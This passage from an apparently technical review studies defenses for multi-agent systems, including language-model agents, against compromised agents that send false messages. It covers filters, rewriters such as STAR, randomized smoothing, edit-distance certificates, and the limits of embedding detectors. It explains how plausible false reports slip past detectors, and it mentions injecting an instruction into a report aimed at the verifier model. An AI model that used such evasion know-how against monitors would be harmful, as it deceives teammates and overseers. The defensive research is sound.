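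Details are also easily lost. Kersting and colleagues added a little random noise to the vectors for a pair of sentences that gave a cost range of $7.7 to $87 million. None of the ten decoded versions had the correct range, and one gave it as $7,700 to $8,700. The decoder alone may have caused some of these errors. PRA-RAG uses different models for its vectors and text, so its error rate could be higher or lower. Choosing a medoid and passing on its original text would avoid the problem.

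### Whether a better distance would help

Researchers can train embeddings to separate opposites. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a method that starts from 50,000 sentences and adds a hedged and a negated version of each. Training moves "I will probably go to school" closer to "I will go to school" and moves "I will not go to school" further away. The encoder still produces one vector per text, so straight-line distances and angles between its outputs obey the triangle inequality. However, this training might not help with a change from "must" to "should", because it keeps hedged statements close to firm ones.

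Programs often calculate distance as 1 minus the cosine, which does not obey the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between neighbouring vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. A proof that relies on the inequality has to use the angle itself or another distance that obeys it.

An NLI model processes both texts together and can compare their claims directly, but its scores may violate the triangle inequality, just as its matches may not be transitive when used to group answers. It is also not necessarily more accurate. Frias found that an NLI model ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83% of the time on one set of examples but only 53% on a separately written set.

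Even a perfect model could not turn compatibility into a distance with a wide safety margin. Consider these three messages:

- "Hold the release."
- "The decision depends on the rollback test."
- "Approve the release."

The second message is compatible with both of the others. If compatible messages always lie within ε of each other, the triangle inequality puts "hold" and "approve" within 2ε. So no metric can keep every compatible pair within ε and every contradictory pair more than 2ε apart. A certificate that lets the centre move by 2R or 3R may leave enough room for it to move from one verdict to the other through a vague message.

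A program can avoid this by measuring only the verdict. It would ask a model to label each report separately, then set the distance to 0 for reports with the same verdict and 1 for reports with different ones. This distance obeys the triangle inequality and, if the labels are right, always separates "hold" from "approve". In the release example, each honest report has a total distance of 2 and each false one a total distance of 7, so the medoid is honest. But each total counts the reports that disagree with that one, so choosing the medoid is the same as taking a majority vote, and the program no longer needs embeddings.

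## Detecting and rebuilding suspicious messages

Votes, medians and centres limit the effect of a false message without identifying it. Other defenses try to identify the false message and repair it to match what an honest sender would have sent. This works fairly well on numeric messages in tests. Repairing text requires working out what the sender should have written, which is a different and harder task.

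### A filter for numeric messages

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) places a filter between the senders and the receivers. The filter's first part, the anomaly detector, is a small neural network that takes a message and outputs the probability that it needs repair. The filter uses that probability to decide at random whether a second network, the reconstructor, replaces the message. Both networks process one message at a time, without the other agents' messages or the receiver's observations.

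The detector and reconstructor train in simulation, where the researchers can label the messages an attacker has altered. The detector learns from these labels and from the team's reward. The reconstructor learns to minimize the squared distance between its output and the original message. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does less harm.

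The attacker is a neural network too. It either adds numbers to the honest message m or mixes in numbers δ of its own, sending

(1 − ω) m + ω δ,

where ω is the weight of the attacker's part. It trains to reduce the team's reward, with a small penalty for moving far from m. The altered message therefore often still contains some of the honest one, and the reconstructor can learn to undo the change. Suppose the honest message is (0.2, 0.7) and the attacker always adds (0.5, −0.4). Receivers would get (0.7, 0.3), and subtracting the same two numbers restores the original. Real attackers vary their changes with the situation, but a network can learn any regular pattern in them.

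### How well the filter worked

Xue and colleagues tested the filter on three communication methods: CommNet, the averaging method from the road-junction experiment; TarMAC, in which receivers give more weight to relevant messages; and NDQ, which trains agents to keep their messages short. In the CommNet test, three predators had to catch prey on a grid. One malicious predator cut the team's reward by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another, and the filter restored it close to its original level.

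TarMAC controlled cars at road junctions. On the easy map, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. On the hard map, the attack lowered the rate from 94.9% to 88.8%. The rate was 93.2% with the filter, but these last two figures are too uncertain to show a clear improvement. NDQ controlled small armies in the video game StarCraft II. Its win rate fell sharply under attack, and the filter brought it back to about 60% on one map and 55% on another.

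In all these tests, the filter faced the same attacker it had trained against. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, CommNet's reward fell by around 30% and 20% in the two versions of the task. Learned filters come with no guarantee, and Sun and colleagues mention their vulnerability to retrained attackers as a reason for developing AME.

Xue and colleagues trained filters against a changing population of attackers. Their method, ℜ-MACRL, keeps a pool of attackers and a pool of filters, and measures the team's reward for every pairing. It uses these rewards to calculate a Nash equilibrium, a mix of attackers and a mix of filters such that neither side would gain by changing its own mix. It then trains a new attacker against the mix of filters and a new filter against the mix of attackers, adds both to the pools, and repeats. This raised the team's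 expected reward in all six tasks, but not by much. For example, it rose from 31.9 to 35.4 in one predator task and from 40.7 to 41.8 in the other. The filters were still trained only against attackers that this process happened to find.

Both parts of the filter seem necessary. Recovery was poor when the researchers replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator, and when they replaced the detector with a random choice of which agent's message to rebuild. However, random messages are easy to improve on, so a better test of the reconstructor would have been to delete the suspect message and let the team act on the rest.

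The experiments never involved more than two attackers. In the main two-attacker test, two of the four agents were malicious, so each honest agent received three messages, two of them false. The filter still restored the team's performance, though it took much longer to train. AME's proof cannot cover this case because most of the messages are false. The filter can work here because it checks each message separately and needs no honest majority, but the attackers in these tests were not allowed to coordinate.

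### When a lost message can be rebuilt

An attacker with full control of a message (ω = 1) can send the same numbers whatever the honest message was, leaving none of the original in it. A reconstructor would then have to work from the other messages and the receiver's own observations. Xue and colleagues' networks do not use these inputs, but another design could.

A reconstructor is certain to recover the honest message only if the inputs that the attacker does not control determine that message. Otherwise, there are two situations that share those inputs but have different honest messages. The attacker can send the same false message in both, so the reconstructor gets the same input and produces the same output, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

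Suppose only one of the nine testers tried the rollback, and it failed. The other eight checked features such as logins and payments and found no faults. The adversary replaces the failure report with "The rollback test passed." The deciding agent could have received the same nine reports if the rollback had worked, so no program, however capable, can tell from them whether it did.

The likely answer based on past experience would be wrong in this case. Suppose rollbacks worked for 19 of the last 20 builds. If 1 means the rollback works and 0 means it doesn't, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.95. Its average squared error is only 0.0475, so the reconstructor would look good in training, but its estimate for the faulty build would be 0.95 when the correct value is 0.

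One of the StarCraft tasks has a similar structure, since only one unit, the Overseer, knows where the enemy is. The 55% win rate on that map is consistent with the condition because Xue and colleagues picked the malicious agent at random. It may not have been the Overseer, and its altered messages could still carry part of the original content.

In the usual version of the release example, where seven honest testers report the fault, a reconstructor could replace the two false reports with two more like the seven, but these would give the deciding agent no new information. Rebuilding a redundant message can help a network that has only trained with full sets of messages and may behave oddly when one is missing. A language model can read seven reports as easily as nine, so the program could delete the two suspicious reports and note the deletion.

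A team can also learn to rely less on any one message. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that 30% of the channels in one trained team carried nearly 70% of its communication. They trained an adversary to block the most important channels, then retrained the team until it could work without them. This may spread information across more senders, but at least one agent still has to observe that information first.

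### Finding the odd message in a conversation

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also uses reconstruction for text, but only to detect suspicious agents. It represents a debate as a graph. Each agent's reply in each round is a node, described by an embedding from the language model BERT, and an edge connects it to each agent that reads the reply in the next round. An encoder compresses the graph, including its history, and then one decoder tries to rebuild the embeddings and another tries to rebuild the edges.

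The reconstruction error of an embedding x is ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt version. Compression preserves common patterns better than unusual ones, so a large error suggests that a reply is out of place. GUARDIAN combines the errors from both decoders into a score for each agent and excludes the highest-scoring agent from later rounds. It trains on the conversation in progress, without labelled attacks. In one example, it removed a malicious agent after the first round and a mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer.

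Most tests used four agents and 100 questions from each dataset. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when one agent argued for a wrong answer. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Method | MMLU, GPT-4o | MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH, GPT-4o | MATH, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no defense | 70.2 | 68.5 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| DyLAN | 80.1 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
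| Inspector | 38.6 | 37.2 | 44.7 | 47.2 |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |

GUARDIAN did far better than an undefended debate, but so did DyLAN, a general method that selects useful agents and stops when they agree. GUARDIAN's anomaly detection gained only one to three percentage points over DyLAN. It is also unclear how well GUARDIAN would work on a team as large as the nine testers. In a test on MATH with GPT-3.5-turbo, where the errors came from the models themselves, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven.

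In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, the agent that GUARDIAN flagged was at fault between 67% and 95% of the time, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. But a high score means only that a reply is unusual, and a lone honest warning is unusual too. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) also points out that a false message can have an embedding close to those of honest messages.

Honest replies also vary a lot. Xu and Ounis measured how far honest proposals lay from their centre in embedding space. A limit wide enough to keep 90% of them would also have let in every kind of attack they tried. None of their measures could distinguish text written by hurried honest agents from text written by a restrained adversary.

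Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how much information passes between agents and between rounds in GUARDIAN's compressed representation. This is not a certificate in the sense used here, because it does not show that GUARDIAN will remove a compromised agent, or that the final answer will stay the same for any number of compromised agents.

### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further with STAR, a defense that rewrites the text. STAR splits each reply into sentences and gives them to a verifier, a language model that also sees the question but not the other agents' replies. The verifier labels each sentence as factually correct or incorrect, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. If it labels a sentence incorrect, it also summarizes the misleading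 claim and writes a corrected statement to replace it.

The suspicion score of a reply is the sum of the confidences for its wrong sentences. If the score is above 0.3, STAR inserts the corrections and an explanation of the error into the reply before other agents read it. It also excludes the sender from the final vote.

In one case, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", and a malicious agent argued for "building". The verifier accepted the agent's first two sentences, about the building's power supply, and rejected the conclusion with a confidence of 0.40. The corrected sentence stated that the band needed power for its instruments, amplifiers and lights.

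One rejected sentence was enough to put an agent over the threshold here, and the same rule applies to honest agents. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true sentences, independently and with a confidence above 0.3, an honest reply of ten sentences would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold. Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught over 70% of malicious agents in every setting, but this figure does not measure how often it flagged honest agents by mistake.

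The main tests used five agents, two of them malicious, over three rounds, with 400 questions from each of three datasets. CSQA tests common sense and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. In the strongest attack, the two malicious agents read each other's replies and either backed each other up or added a new argument. The table shows the percentage of questions the team answered correctly under this attack. In the tests without rewriting, suspicious agents still lost their votes, but the other agents read their messages unchanged.

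| Dataset and model | No defense | STAR without rewriting | STAR without excluding votes | Full STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen-Plus | 72.00 | 77.75 | 84.25 | 85.75 |
| MMLU, GPT-5-Nano | 39.25 | 52.75 | 73.75 | 80.00 |
| CSQA, Qwen-Plus | 53.50 | 67.50 | 80.00 | 82.50 |
| CSQA, GPT-5-Nano | 8.00 | 16.50 | 50.25 | 59.50 |
| LogiQA, Qwen-Plus | 43.00 | 49.75 | 69.00 | 73.50 |
| LogiQA, GPT-5-Nano | 6.50 | 20.25 | 33.25 | 41.00 |

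Rewriting accounted for most of the improvement. Excluding the attackers from the vote comes too late if they have already persuaded the honest agents. STAR improved accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across all datasets, models and the two main kinds of attack, while using about twice the usual number of tokens.

The comparison shows that rewriting a false message is better than passing it on, but not that rewriting is better than deleting it. G-Safeguard, which isolates suspicious agents, did worse than STAR on MMLU and CSQA but reached 52% on LogiQA with GPT-5-Nano under the same attack, compared with STAR's 41%. With seven agents, STAR was slightly ahead on LogiQA too. The two methods also detect attackers differently, so a fair test of rewriting against deletion would keep STAR's verifier and change only what happens to the sentences it rejects.

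### Whose message the rewriter sends

Xue and colleagues had the original messages, so they could measure how close each rebuilt message came. In STAR's tests, the malicious agents had instructions to argue for a wrong answer from the start, so there was no honest message to restore. The verifier based its correction on its own view of the question. The repair program described in *PropGuard* (2026) explicitly writes a new answer to the original task after reading the contaminated reply, and uses the other agents' replies only for reference.

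A verifier can do this for MMLU because a language model may well know the answer already. STAR's gains may therefore come largely from adding one more model that answers the question and giving its answer special authority. Luo and colleagues do not compare STAR with the verifier's answers alone, which would show how much the rest of the system contributes. Pretraining would not help with the release decision, since the verifier has never seen the build. If it rejects "The rollback test failed" because rollbacks usually work, STAR will replace the only useful report with a false one and remove the original report's sender from the vote. Luo and colleagues suggest giving the verifier external knowledge, which here would mean access to the test logs or the build itself.

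In the GUARDIAN tests, a language model called the Inspector read the team's messages and rewrote any that seemed to contain deliberate errors. On MMLU with GPT-4o, it lowered accuracy under attack from 70.2% with no defense to 38.6%. When Luo and colleagues combined the Inspector with the Challenger, which has agents question the messages they receive, accuracy rose in every setting. Rewriting can evidently help or hurt, depending on the prompts and the rest of the system.

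A rewriter may also remove honest disagreement. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) warns that debates can suppress correct minority opinions. An experiment cited in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) gave a language model the full record of a debate and let it overturn the majority's decision. Only 42.7% of its changes were right, and overall accuracy fell. A rewriter makes a similar decision about every message. If it changes a lone warning to match the other reports, the receiver sees nine testers who agree and has no reason to investigate.

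*INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a different repair with the same risk. The method replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be malicious, including that agent's role and memory. If it replaced two testers with copies of a third, three of the nine reports would be based on what one tester knew, and anything that only the replaced testers had found would be lost.

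The rewriter also has to read the adversary's words. A false report could include an instruction to mark all its sentences as correct, or a fake test log meant to convince the verifier. STAR sends all the sentences of a reply to the verifier in one call, so one sentence can influence how it judges the others. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a defense that scores sentences separately, which stops an attacker from hiding a malicious sentence in a longer harmless passage, but its threat model excludes attacks on the verifier. The attackers in STAR's tests tried to persuade the other agents and did not target the verifier either.

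An attack on the verifier would do more harm than an attack on one tester, because a verifier that can edit every report has the same power as the message router. It would be safer to leave the reports unedited and add the verifier's comments as a tenth report. If the verifier is wrong, three of the ten reports are then false, which AME can still handle at k = 1.

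## Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

A receiver does not need to find or repair an altered message if the alteration is too small to change its decision. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing can both prove that the decision will stay the same for alterations up to a certain size, but only with a way to measure the distance between the original and altered messages. Numerical messages already have such a measure, but researchers have to choose one for text, and their choice determines which attackers the proof covers.

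### Margins and numeric messages

Suppose an agent gives each option a score and picks the highest. Let the margin g be the score for "hold" minus the score for "approve". If the margin changes by at most L for each unit that the message moves, then moving the message by a distance d lowers the margin by at most Ld. The decision therefore stands as long as

d < g / L.

With g = 0.6 and L = 2, any change to the message smaller than 0.3 is safe. If L limits each score separately, the safe distance halves to 0.15, because one score can fall while the other rises.

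Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, use a related technique in a system called CroMAC. They assume an attacker can change every number in every message by at most ε. CroMAC calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce. For example, if a layer multiplies two message entries by 0.5 and −0.3 and adds the results, and ε is 0.1, its output can move by at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 in either direction. They then train the network to raise the lowest possible value of the best action above the highest possible value of any other.

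Yuan and colleagues exclude the unlimited changes that AME allows, because they would make the problem "trivial". In one of their tasks, three agents have to reach a goal at the same moment. Under a strong attack, CroMAC succeeded in 92% of runs and AME in 43%. Without an attack, they succeeded in 93% and 98%. These results are consistent with AME's proof, which does not allow for even one altered message when n = 2. Here each agent received only two messages, and the attack could alter both. In a StarCraft task, the two methods performed about equally under the same attack, at 53% and 51%.

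CroMAC's guarantee is incomplete. During training, CroMAC calculates its ranges around a compact description of the environment's true state. Another network learns to produce nearly the same description from the messages, but there is no proof of how close it gets. The researchers also chose by experiment how much change in the description to allow for.

### Adding noise to a team's observations

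Randomized smoothing does not require knowledge of the network's layers. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents' observations, not to the messages they receive. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to the observations and ran the team's policy 10,000 times, and each agent took the action it chose most often. The more often an agent chooses the same action, the larger its radius, which is how far its observation can move without changing that action. The team's radius is that of its least robust agent.

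Each certificate is based on a finite number of runs, so it has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1% and there are four agents, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 4% at each step. An episode of 100 steps involves 400 certificates, of which up to four would be false on average. Mu and colleagues use a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false certificates, which is a weaker guarantee than all of them being true.

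With σ between 0.03 and 0.1, most of the certified radii were between 0.01 and 0.04. When the program could not certify a step, it also followed the second most common action and recorded the lowest total reward on any path. For one team of four, the guaranteed minimum reward was 14.0, and an actual attack reduced the reward to 14.4.

### Language models that exchange numbers

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, by Hu, Dong and colleagues, applies randomized smoothing to messages between language models. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1, and the team has to agree on a single value. At each step, an agent's model reads the agent's number and its neighbours' numbers, then replies with a new number. The program queries the model several more times with noise added to the inputs, discards the most extreme replies and averages the rest.

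For their theorem, Hu and colleagues divide the possible replies into regions, such as "below 0.5" and "0.5 or above". Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a reply falls in the most likely region, and pB an upper bound for the second most likely. If δ is the list of changes to the numbers, the most likely region stays the same whenever

‖δ‖ < (σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(pA) − Ψ⁻¹(pB)).

Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Ψ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Ψ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. For σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.13.

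The proof compares the noisy inputs before and after the attack. Moving the input by a distance ‖δ‖ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers Ψ⁻¹(pA) and raises Ψ⁻¹(pB) by that amount. In the example, a shift of 1.28 standard deviations brings both probabilities to 0.5, so the first region is no longer guaranteed to have the higher probability.

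The limit applies to all the changes together. If two neighbours' numbers each change by 0.1, the total distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, which exceeds the limit. A single neighbour that reports 1.0 instead of its true 0.3 changes its number by 0.7. To cover that with σ = 0.1, the model's reply would have to fall in the same region in all but about one in a trillion noisy runs. Raising σ to 0.55 would also work with pA = 0.9, but noise that large would obscure numbers between 0 and 1.

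Hu and colleagues exclude such large lies by assuming that a manipulated number stays within a fixed distance of the true one. They suggest that the numbers could represent more complex opinions or decisions. But if the agents wrote those opinions as text, the system would first have to convert the text into numbers, and the proof would cover only what happens after that conversion. An attacker who wrote a false report could move the resulting number as far as the conversion allowed.

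The theorem also does not quite match the system, because it concerns the region that receives the most replies, while the system averages the replies. If 60% of them are close to 0.2 and 40% are close to 0.9, the average is about 0.48, and hardly any reply is near that value.

### Asking a neighbour again

An agent also asks each neighbour for its number several times, changing the neighbour's input slightly each time, and takes a trimmed average of the answers. If the first few answers vary a lot, it asks more times. This helps against a model that makes occasional random errors or an attacker that lies only some of the time. If a neighbour gives a wild answer once in ten queries, trimming will probably remove it.

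A neighbour that answers 0.9 every time passes easily and gets the fewest extra queries, because its answers do not vary. Hu and colleagues point out that a lie has to stay consistent to avoid detection, but a compromised sender can do that by following a fixed instruction. In the release decision, a compromised tester could confirm ten times that the rollback test passed. Repeating the question measures consistency, and an honest tester whose log is hard to interpret might answer less consistently than a liar.

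The simulations used ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents in a ring, each communicating only with the agents next to it. Malicious agents shifted the honest agents' final numbers by an average of 0.1251 compared with the results without an attack. The defense reduced this shift by about 90%, to 0.0129. In another simulation, ten drones had to hold a formation in a space of 2,000 × 2,000 × 1,000 metres while malicious drones reported false positions. The formation broke up without the defense and stayed close to normal with it, although the paper shows this only in plots. Neither test compared the defense with a simpler rule, such as taking the median of an agent's own number and its two neighbours' numbers.

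The paper also argues that false information fades as it passes through the team, with each agent passing on a share of about 1 − Ψ(r/σ), where r is its certified radius. This share would be 10% in the earlier example, but it is 50% when r is zero, so the formula predicts that agents with no certificate would still pass on only half of the false information they receive. The theorem does not imply this, and the formula is better treated as a rough intuition.

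### Distances between texts

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to a sentence, and embeddings often place opposite claims close together. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recommends basing Lipschitz bounds for text on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, prove such a bound for convolutional networks, which read a text through a short sliding window. They calculate the most that each layer can magnify a change and multiply these limits to get L. The certified radius is g/L, rounded down to a whole number of edits. During training, they divide each layer's output by its limit to keep L at 1 or below.

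This makes the network much less accurate. On film reviews, an ordinary network of the same design was 89.0% accurate, but its L was about 2,850 and it could not certify any review against one edit. A version with L = 1 was 62.8% accurate, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer. The method did better on news articles, where the network was 74.8% accurate. It gave a correct and certified answer for 38.8% of articles at one edit and 13.9% at two.

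The bound is also conservative. When the researchers tried every possible single edit to the news articles, 62.1% of the answers stayed correct. That check took about 29 seconds per article, compared with 0.01 seconds for the Lipschitz bound.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) works with any classifier. It deletes each element of a sequence with probability p, runs the classifier on what remains, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. An element can be a character, a word or a byte.

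Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. An answer that had a share μ before the attack keeps at least

μ − (1 − pʳ),

and it still wins if this is more than half. The argument is the same as AME's, applied to the words within a message. Huang and colleagues prove that the limit also holds for insertions and deletions.

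Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than log(½)/log(p) edits, so a large radius requires a high deletion rate. The table compares this ceiling with results from a malware-detection test in which the elements were bytes. Without the defense, the detector was 98.9% accurate.

| Bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
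| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The detector can recognise a file from one byte in 200 because program files are very long. The median radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file's length. A 12-word release report can lose much less text. The false rollback report changes two words. Certifying two changes requires deleting at least 71% of the words, which leaves between three and four of the 12 on average.

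Random masking replaces words with a blank marker and keeps their positions. It applies Levine and Feizi's method for pixels to a sequence, and its certificate covers replacements but not insertions or deletions. In the malware test, when random deletion and masking removed the same share of bytes, deletion certified more files at every radius.

### Typos, reversals and rewritten messages

Edit distance, like a count of changed words, does not measure how much a change matters. The table compares three altered versions of a message an honest tester might send, "The build is not ready for release."

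| Altered message | Words changed | Characters changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The buld is not ready for release." | 1 | 1 | Typo, same meaning |
| "The build is now ready for release." | 1 | 1 | Opposite meaning |
| "I restored the old version twice without trouble, so approve it." | Nearly all | At least 29 | Opposite meaning |

Any certificate that covers the typo also covers the change from "not" to "now". If a classifier has a certified radius of one character around the honest message with "not", it must also answer "hold" to the message with "now". That answer is right if an attacker changed the letter but wrong if an honest tester wrote the same text about a build that was ready.

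Huang and colleagues illustrate this point with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word, so a classifier with a one-word certificate must get one of them wrong. The two rollback reports have the same problem. The message "The rollback test passed on the release build, so hold the release" is one word away from each report. If both reports had a certified radius of one word, the classifier would have to label this message both "hold" and "approve". So a classifier that reads both reports correctly can certify at most one of them against a one-word change.

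Some researchers avoid this by certifying only replacements from a list of synonyms. Such a certificate can show that a decision stays the same when "failed" is replaced with "did not succeed", if the list includes that phrase. It does not cover replacing "failed" with "passed", the word an attacker would choose.

A useful radius is easier to achieve with longer messages. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the news articles they could certify against one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. A tester who describes the same fault in three different ways makes the report harder to reverse with a few edits. The team could also agree on two long code strings for "hold" and "approve". If the strings are nine edits apart, a receiver that picks the closer one will read the verdict correctly after any four edits. But the sender then has to put the most important part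 of the message in a fixed code.

### When the model samples its answer

A language model's prompt and settings largely determine the probability of each answer, and a Lipschitz bound can apply to those probabilities even though the answers themselves can vary.

For a choice between two answers, L = 2 is a valid bound for every model, because two different texts are at least one edit apart and the difference between the two probabilities can change by at most 2, from 1 to −1. But the margin g is at most 1, so g/L is at most half an edit and this bound certifies nothing. A useful bound needs a smaller L, which is hard to prove.

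Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their method does not extend to current language models because these are transformers, whose internal calculations have no finite Lipschitz constant in general, and because they read tokens instead of characters. Changing one letter can split a word into different tokens, and the method cannot bound the effect. Testing cannot establish L for realistic texts either, because a single article in the news dataset could have up to 85,686 versions one edit away, and a model that samples its answers would need many runs on each.

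Random deletion avoids this problem because its bound does not depend on how the model works. If each word is deleted with probability p, one edit changes the probability of an answer by at most 1 − p, so deleting 90% of the words gives a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.1 for that probability. The bound still holds if the model samples its answers, provided each call is independent.

The bound is useful only if the model is accurate on the fragments. Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers on sequences with most elements missing, because ordinary classifiers tend to do poorly on them. A prompted language model would have to judge a release from something like "test build hold", and many fragments would not contain the verdict. Huang and colleagues also needed around a thousand runs per file, which would be expensive with a large model.

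The agent must then use the majority answer, because the certificate only guarantees that the probability of "hold" stays above one half. An agent that sampled a single answer could still approve the release almost half the time.

### Tampering and compromised senders

A certificate that covers changes of a few characters suits messages that pass through a scanner, a speech recogniser or a faulty connection, where small errors can occur. It can also cover an attacker who can alter only a few characters in transit, but few attackers are so limited, since someone who can change one letter on a channel can usually change the rest. A digital signature is a better defense against tampering in transit because it reveals any alteration, as long as the attacker does not have the sender's key.

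A compromised sender can sign its own false message and write every word of it. In the release example, suppose all nine reports are 12 words long and the attacker rewrites every word of two of them. A word-level certificate would need a radius of 24 words. Even with a unanimous vote, random deletion would have to remove about 97% of the words to certify that radius, leaving about three of the 108. The attacker could still defeat this defense by writing longer reports.

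Huang and colleagues show that the same proof works when a larger block of a sequence counts as one element. If each report is one element, rewriting two reports counts as two edits, regardless of their content or length. The program then needs to delete only about 71% of the reports at random, so the model reads an average of 2.6 complete reports. This is close to AME with k = 2, and the certificate is now count-based.

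## Plausible false messages and persuasion

A distance-based guarantee ensures that a decision stays the same for nearby messages. But as the release reports showed, the right decision can change between nearby messages and stay the same between distant ones. An attacker who writes plausible falsehoods exploits this. If the readers are language models, such a message can do further damage by changing what they write to one another.

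### When the right answer changes nearby

The general argument comes from image recognition. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a small change to an image can make a classifier wrong. A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the classifier's answer even though the right answer is still the same. An invariance-based example changes the right answer, but the classifier keeps its original one. For instance, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, yet overly robust classifiers still labelled it a 3.

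Training a classifier to ignore changes that don't affect the right answer can make it miss changes that do. Let ε* be the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different right answer. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer to every input within a given radius. If that radius is larger than ε*, a classifier that is right about the original input must be wrong about the nearest one with a different answer. A smaller radius avoids this error but may leave out many inputs that are further away and have the same right answer, such as paraphrases.

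The conflict would disappear with a distance measure that always put inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task. With the measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new input perfectly by copying the label of the closest example.

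If the right answer depends on whether a release report is true, no distance between texts can separate the reports that need different answers. "The rollback test passed" may be true of one build and false of another, but the text is identical in both cases, so the distance is zero. A program would have to check the builds to tell the true report from the false one.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of at least 87% when no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images automatically and 50 by hand, staying within that limit, and asked people what digits they saw. The classifier gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original labels but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it counted the original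 label as right even when people saw a different digit.

There is some evidence of the same tradeoff in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), models trained to give the same answer when synonyms replace words became more likely to miss an added or removed "not" when matching questions. There was no significant tradeoff when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The argument does not require a tradeoff here, since a good list of synonyms excludes replacements that reverse the meaning.

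### What a detector has to accept

Detectors that remove suspicious messages have a similar weakness. Zhang, Zheng and Chen prove this in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* for detectors that score embeddings. One of their test cases is G-Safeguard, which treats a team as a graph with an edge wherever one agent reads another's messages. In every round, it turns each message into an embedding, and a neural network adjusts that embedding using those of connected agents. A classifier then scores the result, and G-Safeguard cuts off the suspicious agents.

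Suppose a detector scores each message's embedding and accepts the message if the score is at least 0. Suppose also that every honest embedding scores at least γ, the margin, and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. The detector must then accept any message whose embedding is within γ/L of an honest one.

To see why, take an embedding h at a distance d from an honest embedding z, where d is at most γ/L. Moving from z to h can lower the score by at most Ld, so

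s(h) ≥ s(z) − Ld ≥ γ − L(γ/L) = 0.

With γ = 0.6 and L = 2, the detector accepts every message within 0.3 of an honest one, including a false report.

This is the same inequality that certified a decision against changes smaller than g/L. A wide margin prevents small variations in the wording of honest messages from raising false alarms, but it also lets an equally close false message pass without an alarm.

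The theorem does not show that γ/L is large in practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that γ/L tends to be large when the attacks in the training data look very different from honest messages, because the detector can then separate the two without a tight boundary around the honest messages. Training on subtler attacks might shrink the accepted region, but it would not help if an honest report and its opposite had almost the same embedding.

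### False messages and honest dissent

Earlier tests mostly used attackers that openly insisted on a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared one of these with three attackers that stayed closer to normal discussion. One changed its position gradually, one wrote messages that mostly resembled honest ones, and one encouraged the honest agents to disagree. The table shows the average distance between messages, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

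| Attack | False and honest | Honest, same answer | Honest, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.236 | 0.114 | 0.198 |
| Gradual | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| Mostly honest-looking | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| Encouraging disagreement | 0.205 | 0.109 | 0.239 |

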